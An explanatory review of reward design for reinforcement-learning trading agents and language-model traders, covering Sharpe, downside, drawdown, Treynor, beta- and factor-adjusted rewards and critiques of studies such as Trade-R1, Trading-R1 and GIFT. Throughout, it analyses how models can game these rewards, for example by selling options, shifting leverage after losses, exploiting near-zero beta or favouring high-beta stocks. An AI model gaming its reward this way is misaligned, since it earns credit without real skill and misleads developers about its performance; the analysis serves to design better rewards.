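In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) tested this with an imaginary analyst who always knew which companies in an industry would beat the others over the next year. Between 1981 and 1999, buying the better half and shorting the worse half would have earned about 64% a year in a typical industry, with no losing years. Yet in utilities the Sharpe ratio was only about 2.5, because the gains varied in size. The CSI 300 index, which takes no foresight to hold, had a higher ratio of 3.31 over the four months of Sun and colleagues' Trade-R1 test, when the market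 was rising.

### Turning the ratio into a reward for each step

A Sharpe ratio needs a series of returns, and a single trade produces only one. If a developer calculated the ratio once a year, the model would get one number for about 250 trading days of decisions. In 1998 John Moody, Matthew Saffell and colleagues introduced the differential Sharpe ratio, which estimates how much each new return changes the running ratio.

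The method keeps a running average *A* of returns and another, *B*, of squared returns. After each new return *R*ₜ, both move a small step *η* toward the latest value:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \eta\,\Delta A_t, \qquad \Delta A_t = R_t - A_{t-1}$$

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + \eta\,\Delta B_t, \qquad \Delta B_t = R_t^2 - B_{t-1}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2023) sets *η* to about 1/252 for daily data, so the averages mostly reflect the past year or so.

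Ignoring interest on cash, the running Sharpe ratio is *A*/√(*B* − *A*²). The reward is its rate of change with respect to *η*, starting from *η* = 0. Writing *A* and *B* for the previous values, differentiation gives

$$D_t = \frac{\Delta A_t}{(B-A^2)^{1/2}} - \frac{A(\Delta B_t - 2A\,\Delta A_t)}{2(B-A^2)^{3/2}} = \frac{B\,\Delta A_t - \tfrac{1}{2}A\,\Delta B_t}{(B-A^2)^{3/2}}$$

The first term in the final numerator rewards a return above the running average. The second term penalises both large gains and large losses when *A* is positive.

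The table shows the formula's results for monthly returns with 2% volatility, first for a model that averaged a 1% gain and then for one that averaged a 1% loss.

| This month's return | Reward after average gains of 1% | Reward after average losses of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | −12.8 | +0.3 |
| −5% | −5.0 | −1.3 |
| 0% | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| +5% | +1.3 | +5.0 |
| +10% | −0.3 | +12.8 |

After a history of good returns, the reward peaks at a gain of 5%, and a 10% gain scores no better than a return of zero. After a history of bad returns, a coin flip between gaining and losing 10% has an average reward of 6.6, compared with 0.3 for a return of zero. The formula rewards gambling in this case because extra volatility brings a negative Sharpe ratio closer to zero.

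Both effects are much weaker with daily data. In the calm bull market, where the index gains 12% a year with a volatility of 10%, the reward would peak at a one-day gain of about 8%. If the next return has the same mean and volatility as past ones, the expected reward is highest when the model keeps its usual position size. The differential Sharpe ratio therefore removes the steady incentive to borrow more, except after losses.

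### Penalising only the losses

Downside deviation avoids punishing large gains by treating every positive return as zero:

$$DD = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(R_t,0)^2}$$

Dividing the average return by *DD* gives the downside deviation ratio, which is similar to the better-known Sortino ratio. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (Liu and Yang, 2025) uses a step-by-step version in which the reward for a gain is (*R*ₜ − *A*/2)/*DD*, so a larger gain always produces a larger reward. Like the Sharpe ratio, the full ratio doesn't change with leverage.

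The weakness is that a record without losses has a downside deviation of zero and therefore an infinite score. The crash-prone position that usually gains 1% a month would get an infinite score in 89% of years.

A drawdown penalty can limit leverage directly, because doubling a position roughly doubles its drawdown. But the details of the formula matter. Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025), in *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, tested one from an earlier trading study:

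$$\text{reward} = \frac{k}{1+e^{-r}}\left(e^{\alpha} - e^{MDD}\right)$$

Here *r* is the return, *MDD* the maximum drawdown so far, *α* the drawdown the developer will accept and *k* a positive constant. While the drawdown stays below the limit, higher returns get a higher reward. Above the limit, the bracket turns negative and higher returns get a lower reward. Suppose the limit is 20% and the portfolio fell 25% from its peak but has since partly recovered. With *k* = 1, a 5% gain gets a reward of −0.0321, while a 5% loss that doesn't deepen the maximum drawdown gets −0.0305, so the model is penalized slightly more for the gain than for the loss.

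Another option is to penalise the average return on the worst 5% of days, which risk managers call expected shortfall. In a 250-day year, this average covers only about 12 days, often from one or two bad stretches, and leaves out the other 238. If those 12 days average −2%, replacing one of them with a 12% fall moves the average to −2.8%. But if a crash has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening on any given day, 78% of years won't include one, and the penalty in those years won't reflect how bad a crash could be.

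### How selling options raises the score

Goetzmann and colleagues worked out how to maximize a Sharpe ratio without any skill. Their method relies on selling put options, which pay the buyer if a price falls below a set level, and call options, which pay the buyer if the price rises above a set level.

Their example starts with an index whose Sharpe ratio is 0.631 and assumes that options sell at standard theoretical prices. An investor who holds the index and sells calls on 84% of the holding, with a strike price close to the current price, raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling calls with a strike price 12% above the current price and a larger number of puts with a strike price 12% below it raises the ratio to 0.743. With every possible option available, the maximum is 0.748.

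Pricing the options under the same assumptions shows what the version with both calls and puts would return over a year.

| Index return | Return on the option-selling portfolio |
|---|---|
| +40% | +24% |
| +10% | +15% |
| 0% | +5% |
| −20% | −38% |
| −30% | −75% |

The portfolio has an expected return of 8.9 points above cash and a volatility of 12.0%, compared with 11.1 points and 17.5% for the index. Its lower volatility makes it look safer, but a 40% fall in the index would leave the investor owing money. The puts pay out in only about 4% of years under these assumptions, so most short track records would include none of the resulting losses.

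Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas, appears to have done something similar. In 1998 it claimed to have "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry". According to press accounts that Goetzmann and colleagues cite, its manager described profits of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

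How much a model could gain this way depends on option prices. Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (*Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, 2011) calculated that at standard prices the improvement is small, and that distinguishing the resulting alpha from luck would take thousands of monthly returns. But investors who held the S&P 500 and sold calls on it have done much better than that. The paper's explanation is that option prices can imply more volatility than the index has, which makes selling options more profitable.

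Banning options wouldn't remove the incentive entirely. Goetzmann and colleagues cite research showing that the returns on small companies' shares, measured against an index of large ones, partly resemble the returns from selling a put. A Sharpe reward could therefore lead a model to favor small companies even if it had no insight into them.

A model can also raise the Sharpe ratio of a whole episode by changing its leverage partway through. In the paper's example, past returns have a volatility of 15% and the best available strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. A manager who has averaged 14 points above cash should then aim for about 8 points from that point on, according to the paper's formula, while one who has averaged only 2 should aim for about 30. A manager whose average is negative should borrow as much as possible. This is a stronger version of the mid-year gambling seen in some mutual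 funds, and a model could learn it if the developer calculated one Sharpe ratio for each long episode.

### The manipulation-proof measure

The same economists later asked what a measure would need for an investor without information to have no way of raising the expected score. Their answer appeared in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), and it sets four conditions:

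- The score must rise with every return, so that a sure profit always helps.
- Losses must count for more than equal gains, so that pointless risk lowers the score.
- Each period must contribute separately, so that a bad start gives no reason to gamble.
- The measure must be consistent with how markets price risk, so that an investor without information has no reason to depart from the benchmark.

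These conditions lead to an average of a power utility function, a standard formula for how much an investor values different levels of wealth:

$$\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1+R_t}{1+r_t}\right)^{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here *r*ₜ is the return on cash in period *t*, Δ*t* is the length of a period in years, and *γ* is the risk aversion from Merton's formula. Θ is the guaranteed yearly return above cash that the investor would value as much as the actual record. The developer sets *γ* so that an investor without special information would do best to hold the benchmark. For a market that earns 5 percentage points more than cash at a volatility of 16%, *γ* is about 2.

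The example below compares two ten-year records, with cash paying nothing and *γ* = 2.

| | Ordinary portfolio | Crash-prone portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly returns | +24% five times, −12% five times | +13% nine times, −47% once |
| Average return | 6% | 7% |
| Volatility | 18% | 18% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Θ | 2.9% | 1.5% |

The crash-prone portfolio has the higher Sharpe ratio because its average return is higher and its volatility is the same. The ordinary portfolio has the higher Θ because Θ gives much more weight to the 47% loss. For *γ* above 1, a total loss in any period makes Θ minus infinity.

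The measure is easy to use in training. At *γ* = 2, ranking portfolios by Θ is the same as ranking them by their average of −(1 + *r*ₜ)/(1 + *R*ₜ), so the program can give that amount as the reward after every period. This reward is the cautious alternative to log returns, with returns measured against cash. With group-relative training, the developer should again avoid dividing by each group's standard deviation.

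A manipulation-proof measure can still reward market exposure more than skill. In the calm bull market, an index fund would have a Θ of about 7% a year at *γ* = 2, compared with about 1.75% for the stock-picking skill that earns 2 points at a volatility of 5%.

The measure also can't detect a crash that hasn't happened. If the crash-prone portfolio has a 10% chance of crashing each year, 59% of five-year records show a 13% gain every year. In those records Θ is 12.2%, far above the ordinary portfolio's score. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* notes that some performance measures, unlike pay schemes, resist manipulation. But that resistance holds on average, across records with and without crashes.

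### Experiments that changed the reward

The master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Filos, 2018) includes an early comparison. Filos trained nine versions of a trading agent on S&P 500 stocks, first with log returns as the reward and then with the differential Sharpe ratio. All nine had a higher Sharpe ratio with the second reward. The best agent's Sharpe ratio rose from 1.36 to 2.77, and its total return rose from 291% to 382%.

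Seven of the nine log-return agents beat an index fund's return of 202%, but none matched its Sharpe ratio of 1.95. Those seven earned more than the index fund by taking disproportionately more risk. The comparison is harder to trust because the thesis prints the differential Sharpe formula with a plus sign where the derivation gives a minus. The printed formula would reward volatility when past returns were good, though the high ratios suggest that the program used the correct version.

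Sood and colleagues used the differential Sharpe ratio to train agents that divided money among US sector indices and cash. They trained on five years of data, used the next year to choose the best agent and tested it on the year after that. They repeated this process for each year from 2012 to 2021. The agents averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.17, compared with 0.68 for a conventional method that estimated returns and risks from the previous 60 days. The tests ignored trading costs.

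This is evidence for the whole training method more than for the reward, because the researchers didn't train the same agents on raw returns. The worst drawdown was 33% for both methods, close to the S&P 500's fall in early 2020, so penalising volatility evidently didn't teach the agents to avoid that crash.

Karzanov and colleagues compared three rewards more directly: the differential Sharpe ratio, the drawdown formula and a new reward based on regret. For each period, they trained 20 agents to divide money among shares from developed markets, government bonds and a conventional portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. The table shows average results on later data the agents hadn't seen.

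| | Before the pandemic: return / drawdown | Pandemic: return / drawdown | After the pandemic: return / drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 60/40 portfolio | 5.6% / 12.2% | 10.5% / 21.6% | −2.6% / 22.5% |
| Differential Sharpe | 5.3% / 10.4% | 9.3% / 17.8% | −2.4% / 21.5% |
| Drawdown formula | 4.1% / 7.3% | 7.2% / 13.4% | −3.8% / 22.4% |
| Regret | 6.4% / 10.8% | 12.8% / 26.6% | −0.7% / 20.5% |

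In the first two periods, the differential Sharpe and drawdown rewards reduced losses but also lowered yearly returns, as their formulas suggest. Karzanov and colleagues describe the agents trained on either reward as more risk-averse, but add that neither reward included trading costs, an omission that may have reduced returns.

The drawdown agents were over-cautious, but in the last period they still lost more than the fixed portfolio, with almost the same drawdown. Bonds and shares both fell in that period, so a model that had learned to treat bonds as safe would still have lost money by holding them. The researchers also found that conservative agents tended to get stuck in poor allocations when training moved on to a new period, so they preferred to carry forward less risk-averse agents.

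The regret reward had the highest return in every test period, but it isn't really a risk-adjusted reward. It first finds the allocation *w*\* that would have had the best Sharpe ratio, after trading costs, given what happened next. It then pays the agent

$$\text{reward} = -\bar{\mu}\cdot(w^* - w)$$

where *w* is the agent's own allocation and *μ̄* holds each asset's average return over the next 14 business days. For any one decision, *w*\* is fixed, so the agent can raise its reward only by earning a higher return. If shares gain 0.10% a day, bonds gain 0.02% and *w*\* holds half of each, an agent with everything in shares earns +0.04. It has beaten the risk-adjusted ideal by taking more risk. This may explain why the regret agents had the largest drawdown during the pandemic.

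An agent trained on the current portfolio return, by contrast, did well on its training data, but its strategy wasn't profitable on new data. The regret version probably did better because its reward looked 14 days ahead and subtracted a benchmark that changes with the market, which makes the reward less noisy.

Liu and Yang found that a Sharpe-based reward can give worse results even when the goal is a high Sharpe ratio. They tested three rewards with two learning methods on data from 2000 to 2020. Their agents chose long and short positions in 200 of the largest US stocks each month.

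| Reward | PPO: total return / Sharpe ratio | DDPG: total return / Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Log return | 24.6% / 0.94 | 6.3% / 0.42 |
| Differential Sharpe | 6.3% / 0.41 | −0.9% / 0.03 |
| Differential downside ratio | 22.6% / 0.85 | 8.2% / 0.62 |

Liu and Yang write that log return was consistently the best reward, but the downside reward did better with DDPG. The differential Sharpe ratio came last with both algorithms. Monthly data may be part of the reason, because it makes this reward penalize large gains more than daily data would and gives its running averages fewer observations. By the paper's definition, the returns cover the whole 21 years, so the best one amounts to about 1% a year.

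Training on the differential Sharpe ratio produced the best Sharpe ratio in Filos's comparison and the worst in Liu and Yang's. The choice of reward matters, but its effect depends on the learning method, how often the agent trades and the market it trades in.

### Adding rules for specific risks

Developers can also keep the return as the main reward and add separate terms for behaviour they want to encourage or prevent. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, have a language model design these terms, along with extra inputs, for a conventional PPO agent that does the trading. The reward is

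$$R_t = r_t - \lambda\,DD_t^2 + r_t^{\text{LLM}} + \sum_j \alpha_j\,\rho_j$$

Here *r*ₜ is the portfolio's return after trading costs, *DD*ₜ is its current drawdown (not downside deviation), and *r*ₜᴸᴸᴹ is a term written by the language model. The model also picks two to four rules *ρ*ⱼ from a list of seven. Some penalise concentration, frequent trading or drawdowns, and others reward diversification or holding cash in a crisis.

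The tests used six groups of five stocks in six half-year windows from December 2020 to December 2023. In each window, the agent adapted on the first half and was tested on the second. GIFT beat plain PPO in 160 of 180 comparisons of return, drawdown and three risk-adjusted ratios. Because these measures overlap and all the groups shared the same six windows, this is much less evidence than 180 independent tests would be.

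GIFT helped most in falling markets. In one mixed group of stocks in early 2022, it lost 13.6% while plain PPO lost 32.7%. Elsewhere, its caution reduced returns. In energy stocks in the first window, GIFT returned 23.9% and plain PPO 40.3%, with almost the same Sharpe ratio. Removing the designed reward terms in technology stocks raised the average maximum drawdown by 3.05 percentage points and lowered the return by 0.57. Removing the extra inputs lowered the Sharpe ratio as much as removing the reward terms did, so the reward terms were only part of the improvement.

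Some of the rules could create new problems. One rewards the agent for holding stocks with strong momentum, which deliberately adds a style tilt to the reward. Another scales down the base reward when volatility is high, by half in its default setting, which shrinks losses as well as gains. The position that gains 1% in 90% of periods and loses 12% in the rest has an average return of −0.3%. If its losses fell in volatile periods and counted only half, its average reward would be +0.3%.

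The size of each bonus also matters. The default bonus for holding at least three stocks is 0.05. If the program adds this directly to a daily return written as a fraction, the bonus is equivalent to a 5% gain every day, and the agent could earn most of its reward without investing well.

### Dividing by beta

Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, combine four measures into one reward, partly to prevent reward hacking:

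$$\mathcal{R} = w_1 R_{\text{ann}} - w_2\,\sigma_{\text{down}} + w_3\,\frac{\mu_p - \mu_b}{\beta} + w_4\,\frac{R_{\text{ann}} - r}{\beta}$$

The first two terms are the annualised return and the downside deviation. The third divides the portfolio's average excess return over a benchmark by its market beta, *β*. The last is the Treynor ratio, which replaces the volatility in the Sharpe ratio with beta. The aim is to reward returns that don't depend on the market.

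The Treynor ratio causes problems when beta is close to zero. The table shows the ratio for a portfolio that earns 2 percentage points more than cash.

| Market beta | Treynor ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 200 |
| −0.01 | −200 |

The Treynor measure divides a portfolio's return above cash by its beta, so the same return can earn almost any reward depending on beta, and a negative beta flips the reward's sign. A portfolio that earns 2 points less than cash with a beta of −0.01 scores +200. Goetzmann and colleagues warned in 2002 that a manager can make a Treynor measure as large as desired by reducing beta.

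A model can exploit this score by buying one stock and shorting another with a similar beta. The betas nearly cancel, so any small profit produces a huge score. Estimation error makes this easier. With 60 daily returns, and company-specific volatility equal to the market's, the standard error of beta is about 0.13, so a true beta of 0.1 could easily be estimated as near zero or negative. Holding more cash doesn't raise the score, because it shrinks the return above cash and the beta by the same proportion.

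Srivastava and colleagues argue that their reward is bounded, but they assume that beta never falls below 0.3. This isn't guaranteed, because their agent can take long, short or neutral positions.

The experiments don't show whether the reward works, because the researchers didn't train the same agent with a simpler reward. On Nvidia shares, the agent reached a peak profit of 42% with a maximum drawdown of 8%, while rival strategies reached at most 38% with drawdowns of up to 15%. On Broadcom shares, it returned 36.4% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.04, but the researchers compared it with the S&P 500's historical average instead of with holding Broadcom.

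In a test with five technology stocks, the agent moved more money into high-beta Netflix and Tesla shares as the market rose between 2017 and 2021. Srivastava and colleagues present this as successful adaptation, but dividing by beta was supposed to discourage this behaviour. Setting a minimum beta of 0.3 in the formula would stop the reward from becoming extremely large when beta is near zero, but the annualised return term would still reward the agent for buying high-beta stocks in a rising market.

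## Does subtracting the market's return isolate skill?

Subtracting the market's return adjusts only for the index's level of market risk, so a model can still raise its reward by taking more. If the market rises 10%, a stock with a beta of 1.5 should rise 15%, which would earn the model five percentage points of excess return even if it had no good reason to pick the stock.

The table below compares four portfolios in a year when the market gains 10% and cash pays nothing. The skilled portfolio has a beta of 1 and 2 points of alpha. The other three involve no skill. One holds stocks with a beta of 1.5, one holds recent winners while momentum earns 4%, and one holds chipmakers, which beat the market by 3 points.

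| Reward (percentage points) | Skilled picks | High beta | Recent winners | Chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw return | 12 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Minus the index | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Minus beta times the market | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Minus the market and momentum | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Minus the market, momentum and industry | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The skilled portfolio ranks last in the top two rows and first only in the bottom row. If the market, momentum and chipmakers had all done badly instead, it would have ranked first even on raw return.

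### Two ways to subtract the index

A developer can subtract the index's return from the return on the whole account or from the return on each position. The example below compares the two methods when a stock gains 4% and the index gains 3%.

| Decision | Raw return | Index subtracted from the account | Index subtracted from the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | +4 | +1 | +1 |
| Hold cash | 0 | −3 | 0 |
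| Sell short | −4 | −7 | −1 |

If a stock returns 4%, the index returns 3% and cash returns nothing, subtracting the index's return from the whole account's return lowers every reward by 3 points, so buying the stock still beats holding cash by 4 points. Group-relative training cancels a shift like this. Subtracting the index's return only from the return on the stock position cuts the gap to 1 point, which is how much the stock beat the index. Only this second method stops rewarding the model for being invested while the market rises.

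The distinction affects Trade-R1. As Sun and colleagues define the reward, each rollout's portfolio weights add up to 100%, so subtracting the index lowers all eight rewards for a prompt equally. In the market-only version, this leaves the updates exactly as they would have been with raw returns. (It does matter in the dynamic version, where the sign of the excess return decides how the reasoning score changes the reward.)

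### An agent that traded Bitcoin and Tesla

Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, subtracted the benchmark from the whole account. They built agents for a contest in which each entrant decides daily whether to buy, short or stay out of Bitcoin and Tesla shares. The agents were small neural networks that received price indicators and a news sentiment score from a language model. If *V* is the account's value and *c* the asset's price, the reward is

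$$r_t = \log\frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}} - \log\frac{c_t}{c_{t-1}}$$

The paper calls this an alpha reward. The benchmark is the asset itself, so an agent can beat it only by choosing when to get out or go short.

Their own analysis shows that subtracting the market's return doesn't change which policies are best if the agent's trades don't move prices. In that case, an agent that would do best by always buying under the raw log return would also do best by always buying under the alpha reward.

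They argue that the subtraction reduces noise, because a long position now earns zero before costs, whatever the market does. But it makes the other two positions noisier. Staying out used to earn zero and now earns minus the market's return, while a short position now earns about minus twice the market's return. For an agent that spends equal time in all three positions, the average variance of the reward rises about 2.5-fold. The subtraction reduces noise mainly for agents that are already long most of the time.

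The training data ran to the end of 2022 and included several booms and crashes. For each asset and each of four learning methods, the researchers tried 180 random settings and kept the one with the best Sharpe ratio between January 2023 and August 2024. They then tested the agents from August 2025 to April 2026. In the table, PG is a basic policy-gradient method and DQL is deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

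| | Bitcoin: validation Sharpe | Bitcoin: test return | Tesla: validation Sharpe | Tesla: test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 1.95 | −34.3% | 1.24 | +16.5% |
| DDPG | 1.87 | +1.6% | 2.03 | +55.0% |
| DQL | 2.11 | −23.2% | 3.29 | +52.6% |
| PG | 1.43 | −14.5% | 1.21 | +14.0% |
| PPO | 1.58 | −33.8% | 1.75 | +2.5% |

Bitcoin gained 289% in the validation period, so holding it gave a higher Sharpe ratio than three of the four agents achieved. The training reward subtracted the market's return, but the Sharpe ratio used to select agents did not, so selection favoured agents that stayed long. Bitcoin then fell by 34%. The team entered DQL in the live contest because it had the best validation score, but it lost 23% in the Bitcoin test.

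DDPG made 1.6% on Bitcoin, roughly what an agent would have earned by staying out of the market for the whole test. But its volatility was 38%, compared with 39% for Bitcoin, so it took almost as much risk as an agent that held Bitcoin throughout.

The Tesla results look better. DDPG's Sharpe ratio was 1.44, against 0.61 for buying and holding, but a Sharpe ratio measured over eight months has a standard error above 1, so the difference could be due to chance. The tests also charged no trading costs. Neagu and colleagues report no agents trained on raw returns, so we can't tell from the results what the alpha reward contributed. The researchers suggest choosing agents over several validation periods with different market conditions, which would probably have helped with Bitcoin.

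### Trading-R1 and the reward it dropped

Xiao and colleagues used a more elaborate index-relative reward in Trading-R0, the failed first version of Trading-R1. The model rates a stock on the five-step scale from strong sell to strong buy, and the reward depends on the stock's excess return *e* over the market. A "hold" earns a reward if *e* stays within a narrow neutral band and a penalty if it doesn't. For a buy or sell in the right direction, the reward is

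$$R = b\left(1 - \frac{\big||s| - I(e)\big|}{2}\right)\min\left(1, \frac{|e|}{u}\right) - \kappa$$

Here *b* is the maximum reward before costs, |*s*| is 1 for an ordinary call and 2 for a strong one, *I*(*e*) is the strength that the size of the move justified, and *κ* is a trading cost. The reward stops growing once the excess return reaches *u*. Calls in the wrong direction receive a separate penalty, which the developer can make larger than the reward for a correct call.

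Suppose *b* = 1, *u* = 5% and *κ* = 0.05, and a move above 2% justifies an ordinary call and one above 4% a strong call. If a stock beats the market by 3%, "buy" earns a reward of 0.55 and "strong buy" earns 0.25. If it beats the market by 5%, "strong buy" earns 0.95, the same as if it beats the market by 20%.

The cap removes the extra reward for a lottery-like stock's biggest wins, and the cost discourages needless trading. But when the market rises 10%, the stock with a beta of 1.5 beats it by 5 points, so calling the stock a strong buy earns the full 0.95 without any skill.

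Trading-R0 failed for a different reason. Its developers combined this reward with a set of formatting rewards, and training alternated between satisfying one and the other. Many answers became short and repetitive, and some had perfect headings and bullet points but nonsensical or missing analysis. The failure therefore provides little evidence about whether subtracting the market's return helps.

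The final Trading-R1 trains structure, evidence and decisions in stages. Its decision reward uses each stock's own returns over 3, 7 and 15 days, without subtracting the market's return. It divides these returns by their recent volatility, combines them, and converts the result into one of five ratings. The top 15% of cases are labeled "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", then 38% "hold", 12% "sell" and 3% "strong sell". The model gets 1 point for matching the label exactly and 0.75 for the right direction with the wrong strength, and it loses between 0.75 and 2.25 points for other errors.

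With those frequencies, a model that ignored its input would score as follows.

| Constant answer | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Strong buy | −0.33 |
| Buy | −0.06 |
| Hold | −0.33 |
| Sell | −0.92 |
| Strong sell | −1.33 |

"Buy" is the best answer for a model with no forecasting skill. The paper describes heavier penalties for false optimism, but its printed table penalizes false pessimism more. The penalty is 2.25 for predicting "strong sell" when the right answer was "strong buy", and 2.00 for the opposite mistake.

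The labels have a similar problem. The text describes them as based on future returns, but the printed algorithm compares each day's smoothed price with an earlier one. If the program did the same, it rewarded the model for recognizing price rises that had already happened.

From June to August 2024, Trading-R1's returns ranged from 2.4% on Microsoft to 8.1% on Nvidia. On three of the six assets, it had the highest return of the models compared. It returned 3.3% on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, while the index rose about 7%. Xiao and colleagues don't compare the model with buying and holding, or separate alpha from market and style exposure, so the source of its returns is unknown.

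The test is also not fully independent of the training data, which left out those three months but continued until May 2025. The model could therefore have learned which companies did well afterwards.

### Does averaging within a group remove beta?

Sun and colleagues write that normalizing rewards within a group "effectively removes the non-stationary market trend", leaving the model to learn which stocks to choose. This is true only if every rollout in the group has the same beta.

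A simple calculation, not from their paper, shows what happens otherwise. In this example, half the rollouts in a group choose portfolios with a beta of 0.5, half choose a beta of 1.5, and none has any skill. The market gains 3% in 60% of periods and loses 3% in the rest.

| Market | Frequency | Return, beta 0.5 | Return, beta 1.5 | Group mean | Advantage, beta 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3% | 60% | +1.5% | +4.5% | +3% | +1 |
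| −3% | 40% | −1.5% | −4.5% | −3% | −1 |
| Average | | +0.3% | +0.9% | +0.6% | +0.2 |

The high-beta half has an average advantage of +0.2, so training makes those portfolios more common. Subtracting the group's mean removes the average portfolio's return, just as subtracting an index does, but the difference in beta remains. Dropping the division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because the high-beta half still earns 0.3 points more than the group's average.

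Real portfolios also move for reasons specific to their companies, which weakens the effect on each prompt. If these movements add 6% of volatility over the period, the average advantage falls to about +0.05. But the effect has the same direction on every prompt, while the company-specific noise tends to cancel out across prompts.

Trade-R1's design may limit the problem. All the rollouts in a group share one of the 15 investing styles, and eight portfolios of dividend stocks probably have more similar betas than eight portfolios chosen freely. Trade-R1 could have checked this by measuring the betas within each group.

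### Subtracting beta times the market

A stronger correction gives each position its own benchmark. If stock *i* has a beta of *β*ᵢ, the reward is its return minus *β*ᵢ times the market's return, after subtracting the return on cash from both returns. In the calculation above, every rollout would receive a reward of zero.

Subtracting beta times the market's return isolates skill only as well as beta is estimated. If the estimate of beta has a standard error of 0.13, which is realistic for 60 days of data, a 10% market move produces an error of about 1.3 points in measured alpha, which is more than half of the skilled portfolio's 2 points.

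Random errors in estimated betas would mostly cancel over many stocks, but a model can learn to look for stocks whose beta the program has underestimated. For example, a company that has just borrowed heavily to buy a rival will often have a higher beta than the one estimated from its past returns. If the program still uses a beta of 1.0 and the true figure is now 1.4, buying the shares earns 4 percentage points of false alpha when the market rises 10%. A language model that reads the news could easily find such companies.

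Another approach is to restrict the whole portfolio. Belyakov (2026), in *AlphaZeroBeta*, required equal amounts of long and short positions and trained a conventional agent with the reward

$$R_t = \frac{r_p - r_m}{\sigma_p} - \lambda_1\,\text{Corr}(r_p, r_m) - \lambda_2\sum_i |\Delta w_i|$$

The first term is the portfolio's return minus the index's, divided by the portfolio's volatility. The second penalizes correlation with the index, and the third penalizes trading.

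Equal long and short positions don't guarantee a beta of zero. If a portfolio puts half its capital in stocks with a beta of 1.5 and shorts an equal amount of stocks with a beta of 0.5, its beta is 0.5. The correlation penalty is meant to discourage this remaining market exposure.

The formula also creates two odd incentives. It doesn't take the absolute value of the correlation, so the agent earns a bonus for moving against the market. Its first term subtracts the full index return from the return of a portfolio that should have no market exposure. If the market rises 10% and the portfolio earns nothing, the term is −2 at a portfolio volatility of 5% but −1 at 10%, so the more volatile portfolio scores higher.

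Neither seems to have hurt the results much. In tests on seven stock indices from 2014 to 2024, the portfolios' correlations with their indices stayed between −0.02 and +0.15. Their Sharpe ratios averaged 1.25 after costs, compared with 0.70 for the best conventional method in each market. An otherwise identical agent trained without the correlation penalty had higher correlations and deeper drawdowns, which is good evidence that the penalty worked.

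But the agents had learned to follow momentum. Belyakov regressed their returns on seven factors in six of the markets. None of the market betas differed significantly from zero, while the exposure to momentum was positive and significant in all six. Some alpha remained after adjusting for the factors.

The size of that alpha is doubtful. The Shanghai portfolio, which had the highest Sharpe ratio, included only companies that were in the index in February 2025, so it left out many that had failed earlier. The paper also reports a maximum drawdown of 67% for the S&P 500, about twice the index's largest actual fall in those years, which suggests an error in the calculations.

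Market-neutral portfolios can also lose money together. Belyakov points to August 2007, when many quantitative funds cut their positions at the same time. A reward that subtracts only the market's return would not account for the risk of holding the same stocks as other funds.

### Subtracting a factor model

The next step is to subtract the return on every known style factor. KTD-FIN's attribution does this for evaluation, and a developer could use the daily return that remains as a reward. The momentum portfolio in the opening table would then receive no reward.

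The chipmakers would still earn 3 points if the factor model left out industries, as KTD-FIN's does. Whatever the developer leaves out becomes the easiest way to earn a reward, so omitted factors do more harm in training than in evaluation. An untrained agent may hold chipmakers by chance, but a model trained on the return left after subtracting the factors will keep buying them for as long as they do well.

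Adding more factors also causes problems. The developer has to estimate the exposure to each one, and the errors add up. Exposures also change over time, so the developer has to keep updating the model, and the same decision can then earn different rewards at different times. Alpha-R1 (Jiang et al.) avoided this kind of drift by fitting the model behind its reward to four years of data and then keeping it fixed, but a fixed model becomes outdated.

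A strict factor model can also subtract returns that came from skill. An analyst who correctly predicts a chip shortage and buys the whole industry has made a good decision, but an industry-adjusted reward gives no credit for it. Someone who knows when to cut a momentum position also gets no credit if the program subtracts the momentum factor's return in proportion to each day's exposure. The developer has to decide which kinds of judgement the model should learn before choosing what to subtract.

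### Ranking stocks and scaling by volatility

Some developers ignore the size of returns and reward the model for putting assets in the right order. In *FinRankGRPO*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter language model each week's news and asked it to rank 15 exchange-traded funds by their returns over the next week. The reward was based on the rank correlation *ρ* between the predicted and actual orders.

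A ranking contains no position sizes, so the model can't use leverage, and a fund that doubles counts no more than one that narrowly comes first. A market rise that lifts every fund equally doesn't change their order. But high-beta funds tend to rank highest when the market rises and lowest when it falls. If a ranking by beta has a correlation of +0.09 with the outcome in rising weeks and −0.09 in falling weeks, and the market rises in 60% of weeks, the average correlation is +0.018.

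The trained model achieved the same score between 2020 and 2025, the highest of the methods in the main comparison. A score that small could come from a slight preference for riskier funds, though this doesn't mean the model was ranking funds by beta.

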